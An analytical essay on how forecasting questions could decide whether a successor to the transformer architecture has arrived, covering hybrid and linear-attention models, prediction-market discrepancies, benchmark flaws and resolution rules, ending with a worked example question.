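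Mamba is an example of how hard it is to measure an architecture's distance from the transformer. It should be about as far away as other RNNs if we treat it as a recurrent network, but much closer if we treat it as a relative of linear attention. A trader asked on the market's page whether Mamba is a transformer, and the criteria don't provide a way to decide.

The forecaster Matthew Barnett instead wrote out a specification. Under Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a transformer-like model needs these parts:

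- an encoder, a decoder or both
- multi-head self-attention, or a close approximation of it
- a feed-forward network that processes each position separately
- positional encoding, a signal that tells the network where each token stands

A long list of permitted changes follows, including sparse attention (which looks at only some of the earlier tokens), recurrent layers combined with self-attention, and decoders that produce many tokens at once. A resolver can check a model's technical report against each item, so two resolvers should usually agree.

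Barnett's list is too strict about positional encoding and too loose about attention. It permits variations in positional encoding but doesn't mention leaving it out. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has no positional encoding in any layer. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of with that design. K3 can do without positional encoding because most of its layers process the tokens in order anyway, so it would be odd to exclude K3 for this. The list also sets no minimum for attention, so a network with one attention layer and 99 Mamba layers would qualify as transformer-like.

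Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* sets a minimum. A model is a transformer if attention performs most of the mixing between positions. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space layers don't. For hybrids, the resolver compares the number of parameters in the relevant layers and, if that isn't clear, goes by how the developers describe the model. The test uses a numerical criterion and focuses on how models mix information between positions, which is what separates transformers from LSTMs.

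The test also depends on labels. The team behind RWKV, a recurrent network that the criteria name as not a transformer, refitted Alibaba's Qwen 32B model and called the result QRWKV6. Latent Space describes the new parts as "RWKV linear attention layers". The model could count as a new architecture because of the term "RWKV", or as a modified transformer because of the term "linear attention". The test also doesn't cover changes in how information moves between layers, such as the Attention Residuals in K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* presents as one of the model's two architectural updates.

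Applied to the same systems, the four tests give these verdicts, some of which involve judgement:

| System | Carlini: recognisable in 2017 | Gao: as different as transformers from RNNs | Barnett: list of parts | First AGI: most mixing by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts transformer | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
| Linear attention throughout | Unclear | Probably transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
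| Qwen3-Next | Unclear | Probably transformer | Transformer | Transformer if its DeltaNet layers count as attention |
| Jamba | Unclear | Unclear | Transformer, apart from its lack of positional encoding | New |
| Mamba | New | Probably new | New | New |
| Diffusion model with a transformer inside | New | Unclear | Transformer | Transformer |

The tests give the same result for mixtures of experts and roughly the same result for Mamba, but they give different results for hybrids and diffusion models, which are among the most likely candidates for a successor.

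Other question writers draw the line differently. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* treats a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as new, so Jamba could count as a new architecture there and as a transformer on Barnett's list. In August 2025, an earlier version, Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, required a difference from "a transformer". By September, Manifold had changed this to "an auto-regressive transformer", meaning one that generates each token from those before it. The new wording fits diffusion models better, but it changes the question for anyone who had already bet. Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?* counts any model whose official documentation identifies diffusion as central to how it generates text. This rule is easy to apply, but it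 lets developers classify their own products.

### One layer under two names

The first-AGI test puts linear attention and state-space models on opposite sides of the line, although their equations are nearly the same. Linear attention updates and reads its matrix as Schmidhuber's 1991 system did:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Wₜqₜ

A state-space layer, in a simplified form of the one in Mamba's second version, does this:

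Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + xₜBₜᵀ

output = HₜCₜ

Here *x* is the input, and the network computes the lists *B* and *C* from the current token. If we rename *x* as *v*, *B* as *k* and *C* as *q*, the only difference left is *a*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes old information fade. Writing out all the steps gives:

output = Σⱼ (aⱼ₊₁ × … × aₜ) (Bⱼ · Cₜ) xⱼ

This is a sum of values, each weighted by the match between its key and the query and by how much it has faded. If *a* is always 1, nothing fades and the layer is linear attention. If *a* is always 0.99, a token 100 positions back keeps about 37% of its weight. It would be strange to call the change from 1 to 0.99 a new architecture. Fading doesn't determine what a layer is called either, since the linear layers in K3 and Qwen3-Next also fade old information and their developers call them attention.

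*On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, from Gu's Goomba Lab, says that none of Mamba's three main ingredients was new. Linear attention already had similar equations, and the mechanism that selects what to keep resembles the gates of an LSTM. Some researchers therefore call the whole family linear recurrent models. The essayist Gwern lists S4, a forerunner of Mamba, in a catalogue of ways to make attention more efficient.

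A resolver could draw a clearer line by asking whether the layer's memory grows with the text. It does in full attention, while linear attention, Mamba, RWKV and the LSTM all compress the past into a fixed amount of space. The resolver can check this without knowing what the developers call the layer. The criterion also matches a difference in ability. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) analyses a task in which a model must apply a series of functions one after another. On this task, adding even exponentially many linear layers to a few full-attention layers helps little. The drawback is that the criterion groups linear attention with the LSTM, which contradicts both Barnett's list and the first-AGI test.

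### Counting the attention in one hybrid

A line between kinds of layer still doesn't classify a model that contains both. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* describes a hybrid block like this, where the mixer is either full or linear attention and LN is layer normalisation:

H = X + Mixer(LN(X))

Researchers can convert a trained transformer by replacing full attention with linear attention in some layers and leaving the rest of each block unchanged. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) addresses which *K* layers should keep full attention so that the model performs best after further training. Replacing the attention in a 48-layer model one layer at a time gives a sequence of 49 models, from all full attention to all linear attention, and no single replacement looks like the invention of an architecture.

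Any cutoff therefore has to be a share, and the share depends on what is counted. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 93 layers for K3, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's linear attention, and 24 use full attention. Full attention is therefore used in 26% of the layers. But if Kimi Delta Attention also counts as attention, as the first-AGI test implies, attention's share is 100%.

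A model's layer ratio also depends on the convention used. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) divides the total number of layers by the number with full attention, which gives K3 a ratio of about 4:1. Others compare linear layers with full ones, which would give the same model a ratio of roughly 3:1. A threshold of "at most 3:1" would therefore reject K3 under the first convention but accept it under the second, allowing for a difference of about one layer.

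Measuring by compute changes the result completely. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, reports that each linear-attention head in K3 keeps one matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. Suppose, as a simplification, that the full-attention layers have the same number of heads and also use lists of 128 numbers. For a token at position *n*, one head then needs roughly:

full attention: 4 × 128 × n FLOP

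linear attention: 4 × 128 × 128 FLOP

In the first case, the head compares the query with *n* keys and adds up *n* values. In the second, it updates the matrix and reads from it, which takes the same work at every position. A full-attention layer therefore costs *n*/128 times as much as a linear one, and the share of the 24 full-attention layers in all mixing is:

24n / (24n + 69 × 128)

| Position in the text | Full attention's share of mixing compute |
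|---|---|
| 100 | 21% |
| 368 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% |

So a quarter of the layers do nearly all the computation for mixing information between tokens in a long text. The estimate leaves out computing the queries, keys and values, and some extra steps in Kimi Delta Attention. If those steps doubled the computation in the linear layers, the break-even point would move from 368 tokens to 736, which hardly matters for a model that handles up to a million.

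The share also depends on the total it is measured against. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If each layer had 64 heads, the full-attention mixing at position 10,000 would take about 8 × 10⁹ FLOP, under 4% of the model's total. The same 24 layers could therefore count as 26%, 96% or 4% of the model.

In November 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which, according to Raschka, keeps the 69 linear layers and replaces the other 24 with sparse attention. If each token attended to at most 2,048 earlier ones, the 24 layers' share of the mixing would stop rising at about 85%, not counting the computation needed to choose those tokens. The layer count is the same, but the 24 new layers may not be equivalent to the old ones, because *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* proves that a single layer of sparse attention can be weaker than a layer of full attention.

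For Altman's bet, an ablation would be more informative than a percentage. If a hybrid reaches the required gain, researchers can replace its new layers with the reference transformer's attention and retrain the model with the same compute. If most of the gain disappears, the new layers produced it, and it makes sense to credit a new architecture even if the hybrid still uses some attention. If the gain remains, it came from something else. Retraining a very large model would be expensive, but researchers could run the comparison at smaller scales and see whether the difference grows with model size.

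### The Rush–Frankle wager

The best-known bet on this boundary is between Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position" in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side. The abstract of Rush's 2023 MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, calls the bet an "off-hand wager", which may explain why so much of the wording is open to interpretation.

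Rush gave his reasons in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (October 2022). He was interested in S4, which was doing well on various tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that their core structure hadn't changed in any important way. He wanted to believe that a researcher in a lab with a small budget could still come up with something radically different.

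In the same conversation he said he expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so he thought developers would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected hardware makers to build chips around the transformer, which would make alternatives harder to explore. He called the wager a bet about the sociology of science as much as about language processing. The wager depends on which models developers build at full scale, and a better architecture could exist that nobody has scaled up, so a win for Frankle would be weak evidence against Altman.

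"Transformer-like" is the vaguest part of the proposition. A Manifold trader asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba, but the page has no ruling from Rush or Frankle. On the podcast, Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mainly from transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

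"Most benchmarked tasks" is also unclear. There is no fixed list of tasks, and it isn't obvious whether mathematics and programming belong to natural language processing. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and ordinary transformers lead on 45, hybrids on 40 and diffusion models on 15. Frankle wins with at least 85 tasks if hybrids count as transformer-like, and loses with 45 if neither hybrids nor diffusion models do. Even if hybrids count, Rush could object that the proposition says "a" model, and that no single model leads on more than half of the tasks. Abandoned benchmarks and leading models with secret designs also complicate the count.

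The deadline is 1 January 2027, and neither man has won yet. In April 2026, Manifold traders gave Frankle's side a 64% chance of winning. One trader had given up a bet on Rush because he expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

### Why forecasts of nearly the same event differ

Metaculus question 16179 has almost the same proposition as the wager. Metaculus combines individual forecasts into its estimate, whereas Manifold's estimate is a price set by trading. The table also includes earlier questions and the market on Carlini's question for comparison.

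| Question | Decided | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 4892 | December 2025 | 85% (October 2024) | 94% (late 2025) |
| Gao's market | January 2026 | 68% (December 2024) | 97% (December 2025) |
| Metaculus 16179 | 1 January 2027 | 72% (October 2024) | 98% (November 2025) |
| Market on the wager | 1 January 2027 | 56% (August 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Market on Carlini's question | 1 January 2027 | – | 80% (November 2025) |

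Barnett also wrote the oldest of these, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020). When it closed on 1 December 2025, its 66 forecasters put the probability of yes at 94%. That is a forecast, not a ruling, but the wording also suggests a yes, because "transformer derived" is broad enough to cover mixtures of experts and most hybrids. Google described Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading models that month, as a mixture-of-experts transformer.

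For 2027, the estimate is 98% on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) and 64% on Manifold's market on the wager. The wording makes this gap of 34 percentage points harder to explain, because the wager's term, "transformer-like", is if anything broader than "transformer models", so one would expect the higher estimate on Manifold.

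The dates don't explain the gap between Metaculus and Manifold either. The 72% on the question by will_aldred and elifland looks close to Manifold's figures, but it is from October 2024. By some point in 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus were at 90%, while Manifold was at 56% in August of that year. Manifold's 64% is also five months newer than Metaculus's 98%, and the newer estimate should normally be higher because there is less time left for a successor to appear. Metaculus forecasters may have become less confident since November 2025, but only a large drop would explain the gap.

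Thin trading is a better explanation. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the number of traders in the market on the wager rose from 126 to 129 and total trading rose from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money, so very few people were correcting the price. Someone who believed Metaculus's 98% forecast could buy at 64 and expect a return of 53% by January, which would attract plenty of buyers if the money were real. The Metaculus forecast also has a weakness, since only 19 people produced it.

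Doubts about hybrids could also lower the price. If Metaculus forecasters count every hybrid as a transformer, and Manifold traders agree with them about everything except that ruling, then:

chance that hybrids decide the outcome × chance that they don't count = 0.98 − 0.64 = 0.34

That would require, for example, a 68% chance that hybrids decide the outcome and a 50% chance that Rush and Frankle exclude them. This isn't absurd, since *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes K3, a hybrid, as the open frontier model. But K3's architecture became public only in July, after the price of 64% was recorded, and most of the leading models are closed.

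Gao's market makes it possible to roughly separate the two explanations. It is also on Manifold, but its criteria favour transformers, because a recognisably modified transformer still counts as one. In December 2024, about a year before the deadline, Manifold traders gave transformers a 68% chance. On Metaculus question 4892, which had nearly the same deadline, forecasters gave them 85% two months earlier, according to the page of Matthew Barnett's question, and 87% a month later, according to Metaculus. The platforms therefore differed by about 18 points even where hybrids were less of a problem. If the same gap applies to the wager, it accounts for about half of the 34 points and leaves 16 for doubts about hybrids and everything else. One pair of questions is weak evidence for this split, but it is enough to make 64% a poor estimate of the chance that transformers will still lead in January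 2027.

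## Choosing the evidence, the judge and the deadline

Even if Rush and Frankle agreed on what "transformer-like" means, they would still have to find out which architectures the leading models use, and most of the companies building them don't publish the details. Anyone who writes a question about methods has to decide which evidence counts, who judges it and how long the judge should wait.

### Six kinds of evidence

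| Evidence | What it can show | Usual delay | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | What the developer claims to have built | None | Weak baselines, favourable tests, a flattering label |
| Independent replication | That the gain is real and comes from the new method | Months to years | Tuning one side more carefully than the other |
| Benchmark standings | Which finished system scores best | Days to months | Training on the test problems |
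| Adoption in leading models | That competitors think the method is worth using | One to several years | Hard to fake, easy to hide |
| Citations | That researchers pay attention to the work | Two years or more | Citing oneself and one's colleagues |
| Expert opinion | How specialists classify a system | As soon as someone asks | Picking the experts or the wording |

Independent replication is the best evidence for settling Altman's bet, but nobody is obliged to do it. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's gain over the LSTM eight years after the transformer appeared. Anyone setting a milestone that requires replication by a certain date should therefore find someone to pay for it, or accept a test at a smaller scale.

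Benchmark standings look more independent than they often are. The writers of *How far behind are open models* examined where the scores on 17 benchmarks came from. On six of them, one independent party had run every model under the same conditions. On four, the scores came largely from developers and other outside submissions, or weren't comparable, and the other seven had smaller problems. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 70% of the scores were from developers' own reports, and developers had put different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. (An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, did this audit and people only lightly edited it, so I would check a verdict before relying on it.)

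### Architectures that outsiders can't see

The statement "the best model is a transformer" may be impossible to check if that model is closed. Users can send it text and read its answers but can't see the calculation in between. They could measure how its response time grows with the length of the prompt, but linear attention, sparse attention and better software might all produce similar curves.

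Companies are secretive about training too. Epoch AI's May 2026 table of models lists no training compute for closed models released that year and labels its GPT-5 figure "Speculative". This is only indirect evidence about architectures, since a company can hide its compute and still describe its network. Google, for example, called Gemini 3 Pro a mixture-of-experts transformer. But a resolver can't learn from such a short description how many layers use full attention, and that number may decide the answer for a hybrid.

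A resolver could assume that any undisclosed model is a transformer, which has been a good guess so far. The assumption is least reliable in the most important case, when a company has found a much better architecture, because the company then has a strong reason to keep it secret.

### Restricting the question to open-weight models

An author can avoid most of the secrecy by counting only open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then list a model's layers and run tests on it.

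The drawback is that open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of resampled datasets. If the open-weight model had to have the higher central estimate, the lag would be six months.

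The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities.

The lags of four and ten months are lags in capability. They seem short enough to accept if they let us check the answer, but open-weight developers can match a score without learning how the leader reached it. If OpenAI built a successor to the transformer in 2028 and kept the design secret, a Chinese laboratory might match its scores in 2029 with a larger transformer. A question about open-weight models would then resolve no, although the successor existed.

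Open-weight models also tend to use less compute. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released five months later. A gain that appears only at large scale might therefore show up in closed models first. But an open-weight developer may be the first to use a new design, as Moonshot's hybrid K3 suggests.

I think the restriction is worth it for a question about architecture. An author who also cares about closed models can ask a second question about them, and the difference between the two forecasts will suggest how much forecasters expect companies to hide.

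### Benchmarks that expire

Many authors ask which architecture holds the state of the art on most benchmarks, as Rush and Frankle did. This wording becomes outdated because benchmarks stop being useful, sometimes within months.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and a program then runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and abandoned it on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, at least 59.4% had serious flaws. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned.

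About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. If no model can solve these without having memorised the answers, the highest legitimate score is about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so any further progress might just mean that models had memorised more answers. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions word for word, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible.

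OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, adopted it for its public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Then OpenAI audited that set too and withdrew its recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model can still score over 70% because some of the broken tasks have lax tests that accept incomplete solutions. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular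 AI coding test is broken*.

Suppose an author had listed ten benchmarks in 2026, and developers stopped reporting scores on five of them by 2030. Old transformers would keep those five records. A new architecture could win on all five benchmarks still in use without leading on "most" of the list. If the list can change, somebody has to choose the replacements, perhaps after seeing which architecture does well on them.

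Benchmarks with regularly changing problems are harder to memorise, but they can be unstable. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked for forecasts of the best score on one such set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the question will resolve at 33% or more even if later problems are harder. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had reached the level expected for 2030 by solving five.

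If a question needs benchmarks, the author should list them, require independent runs, and remove any benchmark from the count once its maintainers withdraw it, though a minimum number must remain. For Altman's bet, loss is a better measure, because the resolver can test both architectures on text that people wrote after training ended, which neither model can have memorised.

### Measuring disruption with citations

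Citations are slower than benchmarks, but a developer has less control over them. The disruption index, or CD index, measures whether later papers cite a work without also citing the older works it drew on:

CD = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. Nⱼ is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite the references but not the work. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites the work together with its references, to 1, when every later paper cites the work without its references.

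Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both it and its references, and 120 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20) / 200 = 0.2, so the work is mildly disruptive.

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) makes the problem with this number clearer by rearranging the formula:

CD = [(Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)] / [1 + Nₖ / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)]

In the example, this is 0.5 / 2.5. If researchers write more papers with longer reference lists, Nₖ might double to 240, and the index would fall to 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 even though nobody had changed their mind about the new work. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that reference lists have grown several times longer over the past half century and that citing habits have changed. A threshold based on the transformer's score could therefore be too high for an equally disruptive paper in 2030.

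*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) partly defends the index, arguing that it measures how far a paper displaces its own most-cited reference and that evaluators can reduce the effect of longer reference lists by using the index's sign instead of its average. In the example, the sign stays positive when Nₖ doubles.

The most-cited reference may not be the method that the new one competes with. The transformer paper cites the papers on residual connections and on Adam, a rule for adjusting parameters, which are among the most-cited works in machine learning. Researchers who use transformers still cite both papers because transformers still use both methods. These citations raise Nⱼ and make the transformer paper look less disruptive, even though transformers have replaced the LSTM. Counting only later papers that cite the transformer paper but not the LSTM paper would be more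 informative. No version of the index works for an architecture whose developer never publishes a paper.

### Epoch's list of notable models

Epoch AI also keeps a database of AI models (3,545 of them in June 2026) and marks some as notable. A model must have actually been trained, so a purely theoretical design doesn't qualify. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, it is then notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

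- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- equivalent historical significance
- a judgement by Epoch's staff that it is at least as notable as models that meet the other conditions

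A benchmark is recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

A question's author could use the list to exclude obscure models, but a notable model doesn't necessarily use a new method. A company can get an ordinary transformer onto the list just by spending enough on it.

The list also depends partly on staff discretion, and its citation threshold differs between pages. The threshold is 1,000 in the older *Epoch Database Guide* and on Epoch AI's main data page, but 5,000 in the documentation. Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't mention a change. A model with 3,000 citations would therefore meet the condition on one page and fail it on another. Epoch also updates citation counts every month, as Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains, and it can add older models that have since become notable. An author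 who uses these conditions should copy them into the question and name a date for the citation count.

### Who should decide?

A question's author can usually resolve it fastest and knows its purpose. But authors lose interest, and they may have bet on the outcome. At the least, an author who will resolve a question shouldn't bet on it.

A named panel of, say, three specialists can judge a hybrid architecture that the rules don't cover. It is hard to find people who understand new architectures and have no stake in them. Noam Shazeer would be highly qualified, but he leads architecture research at OpenAI. Panel members should declare their interests, recuse themselves where necessary and publish their reasons, and the author should name substitutes in advance.

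One company would find it harder to influence a majority of surveyed experts. However, most respondents will spend only a few minutes on the question and won't have inspected the model, so they may repeat what they have heard. A mechanical rule avoids this because anyone can apply it and get the same result, but it doesn't cover cases its author didn't imagine.

Real-money prediction markets differ in who judges the outcome. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, staff at Kalshi decide whether an event meets the criteria, while Polymarket lets owners of a cryptocurrency vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners, so each has a reason to vote as they expect the others to. This usually favours the truth, because it is the easiest answer to coordinate on. But in March 2025, traders who stood to gain called a vote when few people were watching, and voters wrongly ruled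 that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States.

For Altman's bet, I would use a mechanical rule to decide whether the measured gain passes the threshold, and a panel to decide whether the network is a new architecture.

### When the judge becomes part of the forecast

Asking experts to predict what experts will later decide seems an easy way to make a vague question scorable. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys several hundred experts and forecasters about AI. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked the panel "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, as quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025).

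FRI reported that the average expert thinks "there is a 23% chance the world most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted a share of votes, which is different from the chance of an event. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of victory. A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing a third quantity, the probability that the panellists would choose "rapid".

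titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far these quantities can drift apart. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

FRI scored answers by squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely of the two cases, even though her belief would still be 23%.

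FRI corrected the report after Yarrow Bouchard noticed the error and titotal took it up. In the new wording, the average expert forecasts that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match. The correction couldn't fix any answers based on a misreading of the question, which was three and a half pages long. At least one skilled forecaster admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many respondents gave the chance of rapid progress instead of a share of the panel.

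FRI had good reason to ask about the panel, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a direct forecast then can't be scored. FRI also replied that the error did not greatly affect the report's findings. The fix titotal suggests keeps both kinds of question. FRI would first ask the chance of rapid progress, then the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and finally what share of the panel will choose it if progress really is rapid.

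It is easy to leave out the panel when reporting a forecast of its judgement. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The text of *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* correctly reports the median answer of 80%, but the heading above it omits the panel and says that most experts expect AGI before 2100. If a panel resolves a question about the transformer's successor, people who quote the forecast should mention the panel too.

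### The letter and the intent

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket had a market on whether the United States would invade. Its criteria defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket resolved the market as no because the aim didn't seem to be control of territory. Traders who had bet on yes were understandably angry, since many people would call a military attack that removes a president an invasion. But those who had bet on no could point to the definition, which everyone had been able to read.

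The same thing could happen with architectures. Suppose an author requires a network with "no attention layers", and a developer releases one that needs a hundredth of the compute but has one attention layer among its 200 layers. Under the literal wording, the answer is no, but it should be yes if the author wanted to know whether something better would replace the transformer.

An author can reduce such disputes by stating the question's purpose in a sentence. I would let the resolver use that sentence only where the criteria are unclear. Otherwise forecasters can't rely on the criteria, and whoever is losing will appeal to the purpose.

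Leaving the decision to common usage doesn't help much. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Most news organisations at first declined to call his jacket a suit, but some later did, and Polymarket's voters changed sides several times before settling on no. Journalists' use of "transformer" could shift in the same way.

### Waiting, late discoveries and void questions

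A question about methods needs one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. Kalshi once resolved a market on the size of the Oscars audience using figures the New York Times published minutes after the ceremony, and kept that result when the newspaper published higher figures the next day. Polymarket resolved another market using a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed that Russia had captured a Ukrainian town, and the error disappeared after the market paid out. Waiting a few days would have prevented both mistakes.

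For a new architecture, a year is more reasonable. It is longer than all the estimates of the open-weight lag and leaves time for a replication at moderate scale. Waiting longer would catch more real advances, but forecasters would find out later whether they had been right.

The author can fix the treatment of awkward cases in advance:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers publish a qualifying system before the event deadline, and proof of its gain arrives within the waiting year | Yes, dated to the first publication |
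| Proof arrives after the waiting year | No, with a public note of the later evidence |
| A company reveals after the event deadline that it had secretly built such a system earlier | No, because nobody had published it in time |
| Two competent replications disagree | The panel decides, and the answer is no if it can't find the cause |
| The reference recipe turns out to be unusable | The panel picks the closest published substitute, and voids the question if there is none |

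Voiding a question when evidence is missing, so that nobody's forecast receives a score, can distort the forecasts, even though it may seem the fairest response. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the best closed model in 2030 has a new architecture and a 70% chance that it is an ordinary transformer. Its developer would hide a new architecture 50% of the time, but an ordinary transformer only 20% of the time. The chance of a visible new architecture is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, and the chance of a visible transformer is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

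Forecasters should answer 15 / (15 + 56) = 21% if the author voids the question whenever the design is secret, and 15% if the author counts secrecy as no. Readers probably want to know the 30% figure, which neither rule gives. The void rule's error is harder to notice because the voided cases drop out of the record. I would therefore void a question only when the resolver cannot carry out the test, and count missing proof as no. The problem mostly disappears with open-weight models, because the resolver can inspect every candidate.

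## A complete definition, written out and tested

The example question below turns Altman's bet into something a resolver could score. No forecasting site has opened it, and another author could reasonably choose different numbers.

### The question

**Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will anyone publish an architecture that lets a language model match a 2026 transformer with a tenth of the training compute?**

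The purpose is to find out whether somebody has discovered a change to the network itself that is worth a large increase in compute.

1. Period. The developers first publish results for a trained system, the candidate, between these dates. Evidence about it counts if it appears by 31 December 2032.
2. Reference. On 31 December 2026 the question's author archives the code, settings and training text of one published transformer recipe, a mixture of experts with full attention in every layer. Nobody may change it after that day.
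3. Compute. The author trains the reference with 10²² FLOP and publishes its loss on texts that people wrote in 2027.
4. Gain. The candidate's design reaches that loss with at most 10²¹ FLOP in at least two of three training runs. It uses the reference's training text and tokens, in stretches of at most 8,192 tokens. If it starts from another model's parameters, that model's training compute counts too.
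5. Mechanism. The network contains a named operation or connection that the reference lacks. When a team puts the reference's counterpart in its place and retrains, more than half of the gain disappears on a logarithmic scale, so that a gain of 10 falls below about 3.2.
6. Prior components. Earlier publication of a part, or of its mathematical equivalent, changes nothing. Earlier publication of the whole design rules the candidate out only if a system with that design had already reached the gain.
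7. Replication. A team with no financial tie to the developers obtains the results in clauses 4 and 5.
8. Resolver. The measured losses decide clause 4. Three specialists, whom the author names before the question opens, decide by majority whether the reference lacks the operation in clause 5, and they publish their reasons.
9. Voiding. The panel voids the question only if nobody can run the reference and no close published substitute exists. If evidence is missing, or a company keeps its design secret, the answer is no.

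### Why these numbers

Five years gives a small experiment time to grow into a serious test, and forecasters still find out fairly soon whether they were right.

The reference is a mixture of experts because developers already use that technique widely. If the reference were a dense model, an ordinary mixture of experts could pass clause 4 on the higher estimates of its gain. It would also pass clause 5, because a dense transformer has no router.

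A budget of 10²² FLOP is enough to train a dense transformer of about nine billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Such a model is useful, though small by 2026 standards. This budget applies to the reference method, not the candidate, so the target is a loss that the reference method has actually reached. A plateau in the reference method therefore can't leave the gain undefined.

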